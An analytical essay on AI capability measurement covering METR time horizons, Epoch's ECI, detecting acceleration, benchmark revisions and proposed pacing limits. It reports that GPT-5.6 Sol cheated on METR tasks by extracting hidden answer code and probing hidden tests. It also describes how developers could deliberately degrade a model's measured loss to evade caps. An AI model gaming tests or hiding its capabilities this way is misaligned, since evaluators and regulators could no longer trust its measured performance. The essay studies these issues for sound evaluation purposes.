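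To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian grouped similar tasks into 79 families and predicted results on families they had left out. Two versions of the new method both beat a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight versions nearly agree.

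*BRIDGE* (2026) separately found that a straight line linking difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. Both results can be right, because the flat stretch covers fewer than four of the nearly 17 doublings of human time that the tasks span. A straight line can fit the whole range well and still mislead readers about models in that stretch.

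Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, α, and adjusted only the zero point and the size of the units, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's curve may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The ability scale also has a definite unit. In the simpler of the two new versions, a given rise in α multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. But the scale still measures only performance on METR's tasks. If METR adds much longer tasks, the curve could turn flat or steep again, so a doubling from 100 to 200 hours might require far more or far less improvement than earlier doublings.

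### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Several analyses find that the pace of AI progress roughly doubled during 2024, when developers began to train reasoning models. Epoch AI examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score when they came out. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores and used a computer to find the best date for the lines to meet.

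The best date for the change in pace was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year until then and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives an acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

| Analysis | Measure | Date of change | New pace divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | April 2024 | 1.95 |
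| Ho and colleagues, including older models | Combined benchmarks | Mid-2024 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | ECI | Separate trends for reasoning and other models | 2.2 |

The first, second, third and fifth rows use largely the same benchmark scores, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The estimates are also quite uncertain. For the ECI analysis with data to December 2025, the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines beat one in about 80% of random resamples of the data, under the stricter of two statistical tests that penalise the extra complexity.

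The April date is puzzling, since OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September. The method may explain the gap, because it requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the new level.

Epoch AI's later analyses allow for a jump. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the earlier record-setters without reasoning. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the other. Reasoning models therefore seem to have brought both a one-off gain and a faster trend.

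In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this conclusion on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits past data, because a more flexible curve can always fit that data more closely.

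Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. Epoch AI also checked that more frequent model releases hadn't caused the effect.

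WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and developers have had little reason to train for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in writing or management may not have sped up as much.

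The tests could also have produced some of the acceleration. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. If the tests shifted towards those subjects at the same time as the models did, the ECI would rise faster even if general ability kept improving at the same rate. METR's collection could create a similar effect because it combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones. The longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, so steady improvement could look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

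A fault at one point on a scale should affect every developer whose models pass that point. The company trends nostalgebraist describes don't fit this pattern well, because OpenAI's scores began rising faster when the best models scored in the 130s, and Anthropic's only when its best model scored about 150. This difference is evidence against a simple fault in the scale, though a gradual shift in the mix of tests could still have exaggerated both accelerations.

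### How many months ahead?

A gain of 7 points means little to most people. We can make it easier to understand by working out how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it:

time ahead = (score − score predicted by the trend) / yearly rate of progress

At 14 points a year, a model 7 points above the trend is half a year ahead. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a model whose horizon is twice the predicted length is one doubling time ahead.

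AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used this approach in its study of discontinuous progress, reported in 2020. The group searched nearly forty historical technology trends for sudden jumps and measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to make the same gain. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend.

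On the ECI, OpenAI's o1 was a clear leap by this standard. It scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend for models without reasoning had reached 134.3. That trend rose by about 6.4 points a year, so o1 was roughly 16 months ahead of it. But o1 was only about six weeks ahead of the later trend for reasoning models. Anyone reporting a leap in months therefore needs to say which trend they measured it against.

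No record-setting model since o1 has been further ahead of the reasoning trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, was also about six weeks ahead, and Claude Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead. In mid-August the best score was still Fable 5's 162.5, by then two points below the trend, so the public index had shown no new acceleration.

Ordinary variation limits how small a leap we can recognise. On the day Fable 5 came out, the trend was at 162.0, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 158.9 to 166.9 for a new record-setting model. A model would have needed to be more than four months ahead of the trend to exceed that range. METR's measure is less precise for some models. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

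Dividing the gain by the trend's yearly rate gives a result that doesn't depend on the size of the units. If Epoch AI doubled every ECI score, the gain and the yearly rate would both double, and the answer in months would stay the same. But stretching the scale unevenly can change the result. In the example at the start, suppose the third developer release had scored 157 instead of 150. On the original scale, with a trend of 10 points a year, it would be 0.7 years ahead. On the converted scale, its value would be about 6.5 instead of 4. Someone who continued the trend on that scale at the latest rate, 2 units a year, would put it 1.25 years ahead. The two answers agree only if both calculations assume the same future path for the trend.

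Different measures can disagree far more than this. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, a drop that would have taken nearly seven years at the rate before 2026. There was no comparable change in the ECI. A developer that announced "seven years of progress in one" would be describing prediction error on its own code, and users might notice a much smaller difference.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

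Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most debated recent case. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's later figures. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the jump as about half a year of normal progress in two months, although its title gives a higher figure. The jump is hard to describe partly because a model's lead over the trend differs from its total gain since the last model. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend and Mythos Preview arrived two months later and five months ahead of the trend, the total gain was about seven months of normal progress.

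The lead was somewhat larger in cybersecurity, where the model drew the most attention. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits security weaknesses, so the figure is weaker evidence of a lead in finding them.

One model isn't enough to tell whether a leap is the start of an acceleration. After a one-off leap of 7 points on a trend of 14 points a year, later models would stay about 7 points above the old line. If the pace had also doubled, they would be 21 points above it a year later. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line. But it was a weaker model and didn't raise the company's best score, so its result is weak evidence of whether the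 best models would keep improving at the faster pace.

### How soon could we detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data, where they knew when progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, they created 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty and 600 imaginary models spanning ten years, with the pace of progress doubling at the start of 2027. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Then they estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two lines to the estimates for the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

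With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to find, because the method mostly needed enough new models to separate a change of slope from random variation.

The method detected accelerations quickly but raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it still flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real acceleration occurred in one of every ten periods and the method always caught it, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason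 to investigate.

The method can also miss a real change. On actual data, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used to flag an acceleration. It would have missed the clearest acceleration in the record, even with more than a year of later scores. Lowering the threshold would catch it but produce more false alarms.

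Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two lines to its AECI scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an outside guide to the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the company splits the series at an earlier model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up. According to the guide's *Overview*, the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the series. With a threshold of 2, the choice of split alone could determine whether the ratio exceeds it.

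Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of progress caused by AI, and the slope can't identify a cause. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that AI hadn't caused such a doubling. The researchers behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that earlier models hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself, and found them overstated.

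Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also depends on enough computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double overall progress. This estimate depends on how much progress increases when researchers produce more, which is hard to measure. The interviews are more direct evidence, but the company has shared their details only with outside reviewers because those details would reveal its research.

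The test also had a built-in delay. Mythos Preview hadn't yet contributed to a successor, so the slope up to it could reflect help only from earlier models. Anthropic's later scores are consistent with a faster pace. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, its AECI rose at more than 20 points a year, although the company may have recalculated the scale since April. To check METR's view that AI doing AI research caused most of the acceleration, outsiders would need records of which advances produced the gains and how much of the work on each Claude did.

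## How to keep results comparable when tests and settings change

METR has published three different time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, though the model did not change. It first estimated 289 minutes, raised this to 320 in January 2026 when it enlarged its set of tasks, and lowered it to 293 in March after correcting a mistake in its calculations.

Other published series also shift when testers add harder tasks, fix faulty ones, switch software, allow more computing effort per question, or change the rule for which result counts. These revisions usually make the newest scores more accurate. But a trend compares new scores with old ones, so a revision can create an apparent change in the pace of progress or hide a real one.

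### How new tasks changed METR's trend

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measure with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new set were unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

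| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 | Horizon in version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

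The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which means version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. METR considers the new set better overall and accepts the change.

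Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The intervals measure how much a result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their results should differ by much less than the intervals allow.

METR also changed the software that runs its tests, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both sets of tasks in both systems. These are the horizons for o3:

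| Tasks | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old set | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New set | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the software. If it had tested only the old tasks in Vivaria and the new ones in Inspect, it couldn't have separated the effect of the software from that of the tasks.

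### A correction that affected the newest models most

The March correction concerned the curve that METR fits to each model's successes and failures. Its program penalised steep curves, a common way to prevent extreme results, but the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon.

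Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

Even a few results on easy tasks can strongly affect the estimate for a top model. As an experiment, METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Fixing a few faulty short tasks could therefore lower a leading model's horizon by hours.

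### Which of a model's results should count?

Many recent models have several effort settings, which control how long they reason before answering. Epoch AI used to score these settings separately on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its older data, for example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort had an ECI of 142.0. When the index launched, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150.

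Epoch AI later switched to using each model's strongest results across all settings, which Mordi says makes companies easier to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index takes the highest score on each benchmark separately, so a model's ECI can combine a high-effort result on one test with a medium-effort result on another. The resulting score is suited to measuring a model's best performance, but it is a poor guide to performance at any one setting.

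The new rule can also change the scale itself, because GPT-5 is one of the two models that define it. Suppose GPT-5 at its best would have scored 152 on the old scale, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 130. Epoch AI now sets GPT-5 at its best to 150, so 22 old points become 20 new ones. A model that scored 160 before would now score:

130 + (160 − 130) × 20/22 ≈ 157.3

This model would lose almost three points without any change in its own results. Every yearly gain would also shrink by 9%, though comparisons of pace would not change.

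Taking the best of several results also tends to inflate scores through luck. Suppose a model performs equally well at four settings, and each measured score has a standard error of three percentage points. The highest of the four scores will be about three points too high on average. Newer models often have more settings and so more chances at a lucky score, which may make the trend look slightly too steep. Averaging more runs at each setting reduces the problem.

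Correcting a test's errors can have larger effects. FrontierMath's first version had an error rate of 43% in its main tiers, so Epoch AI rescales scores as if the highest possible result were 57%. GPT-5's raw score of 25% becomes 44%. If a model has also taken the corrected second version, Epoch AI uses only its score on that version.

The index has also grown from nearly 40 benchmarks at launch to 59, and each refit can shift old scores slightly, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

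### Artificial Analysis's falling scores

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several tests. Adding a harder test therefore lowers the scores of all models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions for 2026 alone. The best score has gone down and up as the tests changed:

| Version | Date | Best model | Score |
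|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

GPT-5.2's score fell 23 points between the first two versions, although the model itself had not changed. The ranking changed too. Aigazine reported that Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in version 3.0. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a* later reported that Opus 4.5 had moved ahead.

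Half the weight in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index goes to tests or question sets that weren't in version 4.3. The most heavily weighted include FrontierCode 2.0, which assesses whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, and a set of scientific tasks that agents complete by typing commands. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that 60% of the weight now goes to tests that are private or have hidden answers.

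The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The second figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released the weights. IT之家 attributes the wider gap to open models no longer benefiting from training on public questions.

That may be part of the explanation, but the new tests also spread scores out more. The gap between the highest and lowest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Leaked questions are unlikely to have widened these gaps, because every setting of a model has the same training. If the new tests doubled all gaps, the open models' deficit would grow from 3 points to 6. The other 6 points of their new 12-point deficit would have to come from something else, such as less leakage or more weight on tasks that open models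 find hard.

Even a change in grading can raise or lower scores on the index. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade answers and updated one test, and scores rose slightly. In September it raised the time limit for checking scientific code from 60 seconds to 300, because some correct programs had run too slowly to pass.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

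METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal hidden tests.

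The model's time horizon depended heavily on how these attempts counted:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the choice of rule can change the estimate as much as 16 months of progress would.

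Different rules for scoring cheating can produce very different success rates. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly six times, fails honestly six times and cheats eight times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

None of the rules shows what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve those tasks, though it might have solved some honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several long tasks that were especially useful for locating the horizon, which is why the interval reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

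Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would place the model near Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

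The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes comparisons over time less reliable. If newer models cheat more often, the rule lowers their scores more than those of older models, and progress looks slower than it is. The wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so testers would need to record that wording.

### How to join two versions of a test

To continue a series after changing a test, testers need to run the old and new versions on the same models. They can then estimate how to convert one set of scores into the other and publish both series for the period where they overlap.

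Suppose three models have these time horizons:

| Model | Old version | New version | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | 72 minutes | 1.2 |
| B | 120 minutes | 156 minutes | 1.3 |
| C | 240 minutes | 264 minutes | 1.1 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is about 1.20. If a retired model had a horizon of 30 minutes on the old version, the testers would estimate 36 minutes on the new one. But with only three models, the 95% interval for the conversion factor runs from about 0.97 to 1.47, so the retired model's converted horizon could be anywhere from 29 to 44 minutes, even before counting the uncertainty in its original score.

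A single factor wouldn't work for METR's move to version 1.1, because the horizons of the GPT-4 models fell while the others rose. A better conversion uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, a doubling on the old version is also a doubling on the new one. Fitting this line to the seven models in the first table, half of those that METR re-estimated, gives a b of about 1.26, with a standard error of 0.07. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, which matches the new figure. The change in scale is therefore enough to explain the apparent speed-up, without any change in how fast models improved.

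The line is less reliable for individual models. It converts Claude Opus 4.5's old horizon of 289 minutes to about 440 minutes, but the model's measured horizon on the new version was 320 minutes. Anyone who needs an accurate score for a particular model should rerun that model on the new version if possible.

METR also published a long trend that combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. Its doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. But METR didn't convert the three early estimates or run those models on the new tasks. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon as they lowered GPT-4's, part of the change between GPT-3.5 and the later models comes from the switch in tasks. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weak evidence that the two versions agree over the whole period.

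### How errors build up

Every join adds some error. If each conversion has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, the error after k joins is about:

s × √k

If the errors all point the same way, they build up much faster. The table assumes an error of 5% at each join.

| Number of joins | Typical error if independent | Error if all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
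| 4 | 10% | 22% |
| 8 | 14% | 48% |

Joining Artificial Analysis's nine versions from 2026 in sequence would take eight joins. Some of those versions changed very little, so the errors from joining them might be much smaller than 5%, but version 5 replaced half the tests, which could cause a larger error.

Leaked questions could cause errors in the same direction. Suppose the models used for a join have seen answers to the old test but not the new one. Their scores on the old test are too high, so the new test looks harder than it is. Later models then get too much credit for doing well on it. If this happens at every join, the series will exaggerate progress a little more each time.

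Testers can avoid a long chain of comparisons between versions by running a few old models on every new version. This links the latest version directly to the earliest one. But the old models must still succeed at some tasks, since a score of zero wouldn't show how far they were below the new test's level. Including some easy tasks in each version would help.

### Should old scores stay fixed?

The writer datamager built an index that keeps results comparable when tests change. School exams can do this by reusing some questions from year to year, but AI developers might train on reused questions, so datamager uses old models as the fixed points instead. For example, o1 stays at 1,200 and GPT-5 at 1,571. If all models do badly on a new test, the method treats the test as hard and doesn't change the old scores.

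A fixed scale makes a long series easy to read. According to datamager, Artificial Analysis's best score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the models had improved. On the fixed scale, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900, well above GPT-5. When datamager measured old models again with a new set of tests, their scores came within 1% of the originals. This is better evidence that results stay comparable than the published scores never changing, which is true by design.

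The drawback of leaving past scores unchanged is that any mistakes in them remain. If an old model did badly because of faulty software, the index will preserve that error, which may distort difficulty estimates for later tests. A joint fit like that of Ho and colleagues can correct such mistakes as new results arrive. It also uses all the models that tests share, so it doesn't depend on a single chain of links between tests. However, its past scores keep changing.

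I think testers should refit the scale and keep a dated copy of every earlier version. Readers would get the best current estimate and could still see the estimates available when someone made a forecast or decision. They could also check whether an apparent speed-up came from new models or from revised scores for old ones.

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index for long-term comparisons alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index uses item response theory and covers major language models released since November 2022. Artificial Analysis describes it as a scale that stays consistent over time. The Intelligence Index remains the firm's main measure of current models, so the firm can replace easy tests there without disrupting the long-term comparison. The Progress Index still depends on good links between tests, and a consistent method can't make up for missing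 results.

### What a comparable report would contain

A result is easier to compare if readers know how the testers produced it and how much it might change under other reasonable choices.

| Item | What to publish | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, effort setting, prompt, tools and limits | Artificial Analysis publishes detailed settings for its tests |
| Attempts and cost | Attempts per task and average cost of each | METR typically makes eight attempts, and Artificial Analysis makes one to five |
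| Test version | Version number, date and list of changes | Artificial Analysis keeps a public version history |
| Uncertainty | An interval and the errors it covers | Epoch AI gives 90% intervals |
| Cheating | How often it happened and the score under each rule | METR gave the score under each rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how often it cheated |
| Leaked questions | Scores with and without public tasks | METR compared these in March 2026 |
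| Older models | Old and new scores side by side | METR did this for version 1.1 |

A model's settings can affect its score as much as the choice of model. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. If its top score of 58 came from the highest setting, it would score about 35 at the lowest, slightly below the 36 that IT之家 reports for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

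The long-term charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use each model's highest-scoring effort setting, so a rise can partly reflect larger budgets. A second line showing the best result under a fixed budget, such as $1 per task, would show how much of the rise is due to larger budgets.

Developers often report scores without the details needed to reproduce them. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of about three points. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap, but it can't identify the exact cause because published scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Someone comparing a developer's score for one model with an independent tester's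 score for another could easily mistake a ten-point gap like this for progress.

METR's published intervals leave out errors in the human completion times. One rough adjustment for those errors would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR considers the size of this effect very uncertain. Including such estimates in a report would show readers that the true uncertainty is larger than the published interval.

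Reports should also give the score without any tasks whose answers may have leaked. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 40% lower without the public tasks, which shows how much a result can depend on a few tasks. The drop doesn't prove a leak, since Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

A model's score can also depend on when it was reported. METR originally gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. In January 2026 it listed the same model at 2 hours 53 minutes under the old version of the measure. The difference is small compared with the confidence intervals, but someone comparing two similar models could mistake it for a gradual gain.

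Raschka (2026) handles revisions well in an online gallery of AI model designs, which shows scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the Intelligence Index side by side, with the date of each set of data. If a model has no version 5 score, Raschka leaves the entry blank instead of using an older one. On 2 November, a few days after version 5 came out, only 15 of the gallery's 87 models with Artificial Analysis pages had a version 5 total.

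Rescoring older models is probably the hardest part. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to independent testers. Open-weight models are useful even when they aren't among the best, because testers can keep their own copies and run them on every new version of a test.

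## Whether a measure can set limits on AI development

Researchers who track progress want accurate scores, because misleading ones would send their own work in the wrong direction. But a company that has to stop development when its model reaches a certain score benefits from making the model look less capable than it is. This is much easier than making it look more capable, just as it is easier to fail a physics exam on purpose than to pass one without knowing physics. Keeping test questions secret helps prevent inflated scores but does almost nothing to prevent deflated ones.

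A regulator can enforce a fixed ceiling on capability using a scale that lacks the equal steps needed for tracking, because the regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below the ceiling. Stretching the scale would move the ceiling and the models together. A limit on the rate of progress, such as 10 points a year, does need equal steps. Otherwise, the same series of models could exceed the limit on one scale but not on another.

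### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

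Pachocki was more specific about the measure in November, when he suggested common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" in OpenAI's article. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone, and further limits would follow. He expects new abilities to appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose a value for the first limit.

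On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Three cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two are general pacing of the frontier and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. General pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

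A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

By Faisal's account, Kaplan's article of 4 December proposes combining a score such as the ECI for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results, and developers would follow Amodei's waiting period. Kaplan would still track loss, but not rely on it alone.

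| Proposed limit | When a result is available | What outsiders would need | How a developer could stay within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | The base model, test text and training code | Make the model predict slightly worse on purpose |
| Score of the finished model | After post-training | The model with its best tools and settings | Test it with weak prompts or little reasoning time |
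| AI's speed-up of research | After months of use | Internal records and interviews with staff | Credit the gains to people or computing power |
| Wait before internal use | No score needed, except to decide which models count | Logs of how staff use the model | Call the model a minor update, or the research safety work |

### Making a good predictor look worse

Lower loss means a better model, so a limit on loss is a minimum that developers promise not to go below. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give no probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could try subtler ones.

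Suppose the minimum is 0.76 and a developer's new model would score 0.70. The developer has to add 0.06 to the average, and it can do so by spoiling one token in every hundred:

0.01 × 6 = 0.06

Adding 6 to the loss on a token divides the probability of the correct token by e⁶, or about 400. If the model were made worse only at predicting words in code comments, it might still write code as well as before, and a little more training could repair the damage after the test. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that evading the limit in such ways would have almost no downside.

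Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors check for cheating by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model briefly to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They think auditors would probably catch flagrant cheating. Ordinary research is harder to judge. A developer might switch tokenisers, or train its model to predict several tokens at once, for sound engineering reasons, and the model's loss would no longer be comparable with the agreed minimum. Someone would have to rule on each case, and Pachocki doesn't say who.

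### Would developers turn to reinforcement learning?

Kaplan's main objection is that a cap on loss would leave developers free to improve their models through reinforcement learning. Such a cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. OpenAI has already worked under something like a loss cap, though it didn't agree to one. Its models' loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their public ECI rose by 27 points.

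Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the cap. If post-training only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, as Pachocki believes, its gains should eventually run out and the cap should begin to work, though nobody knows when.

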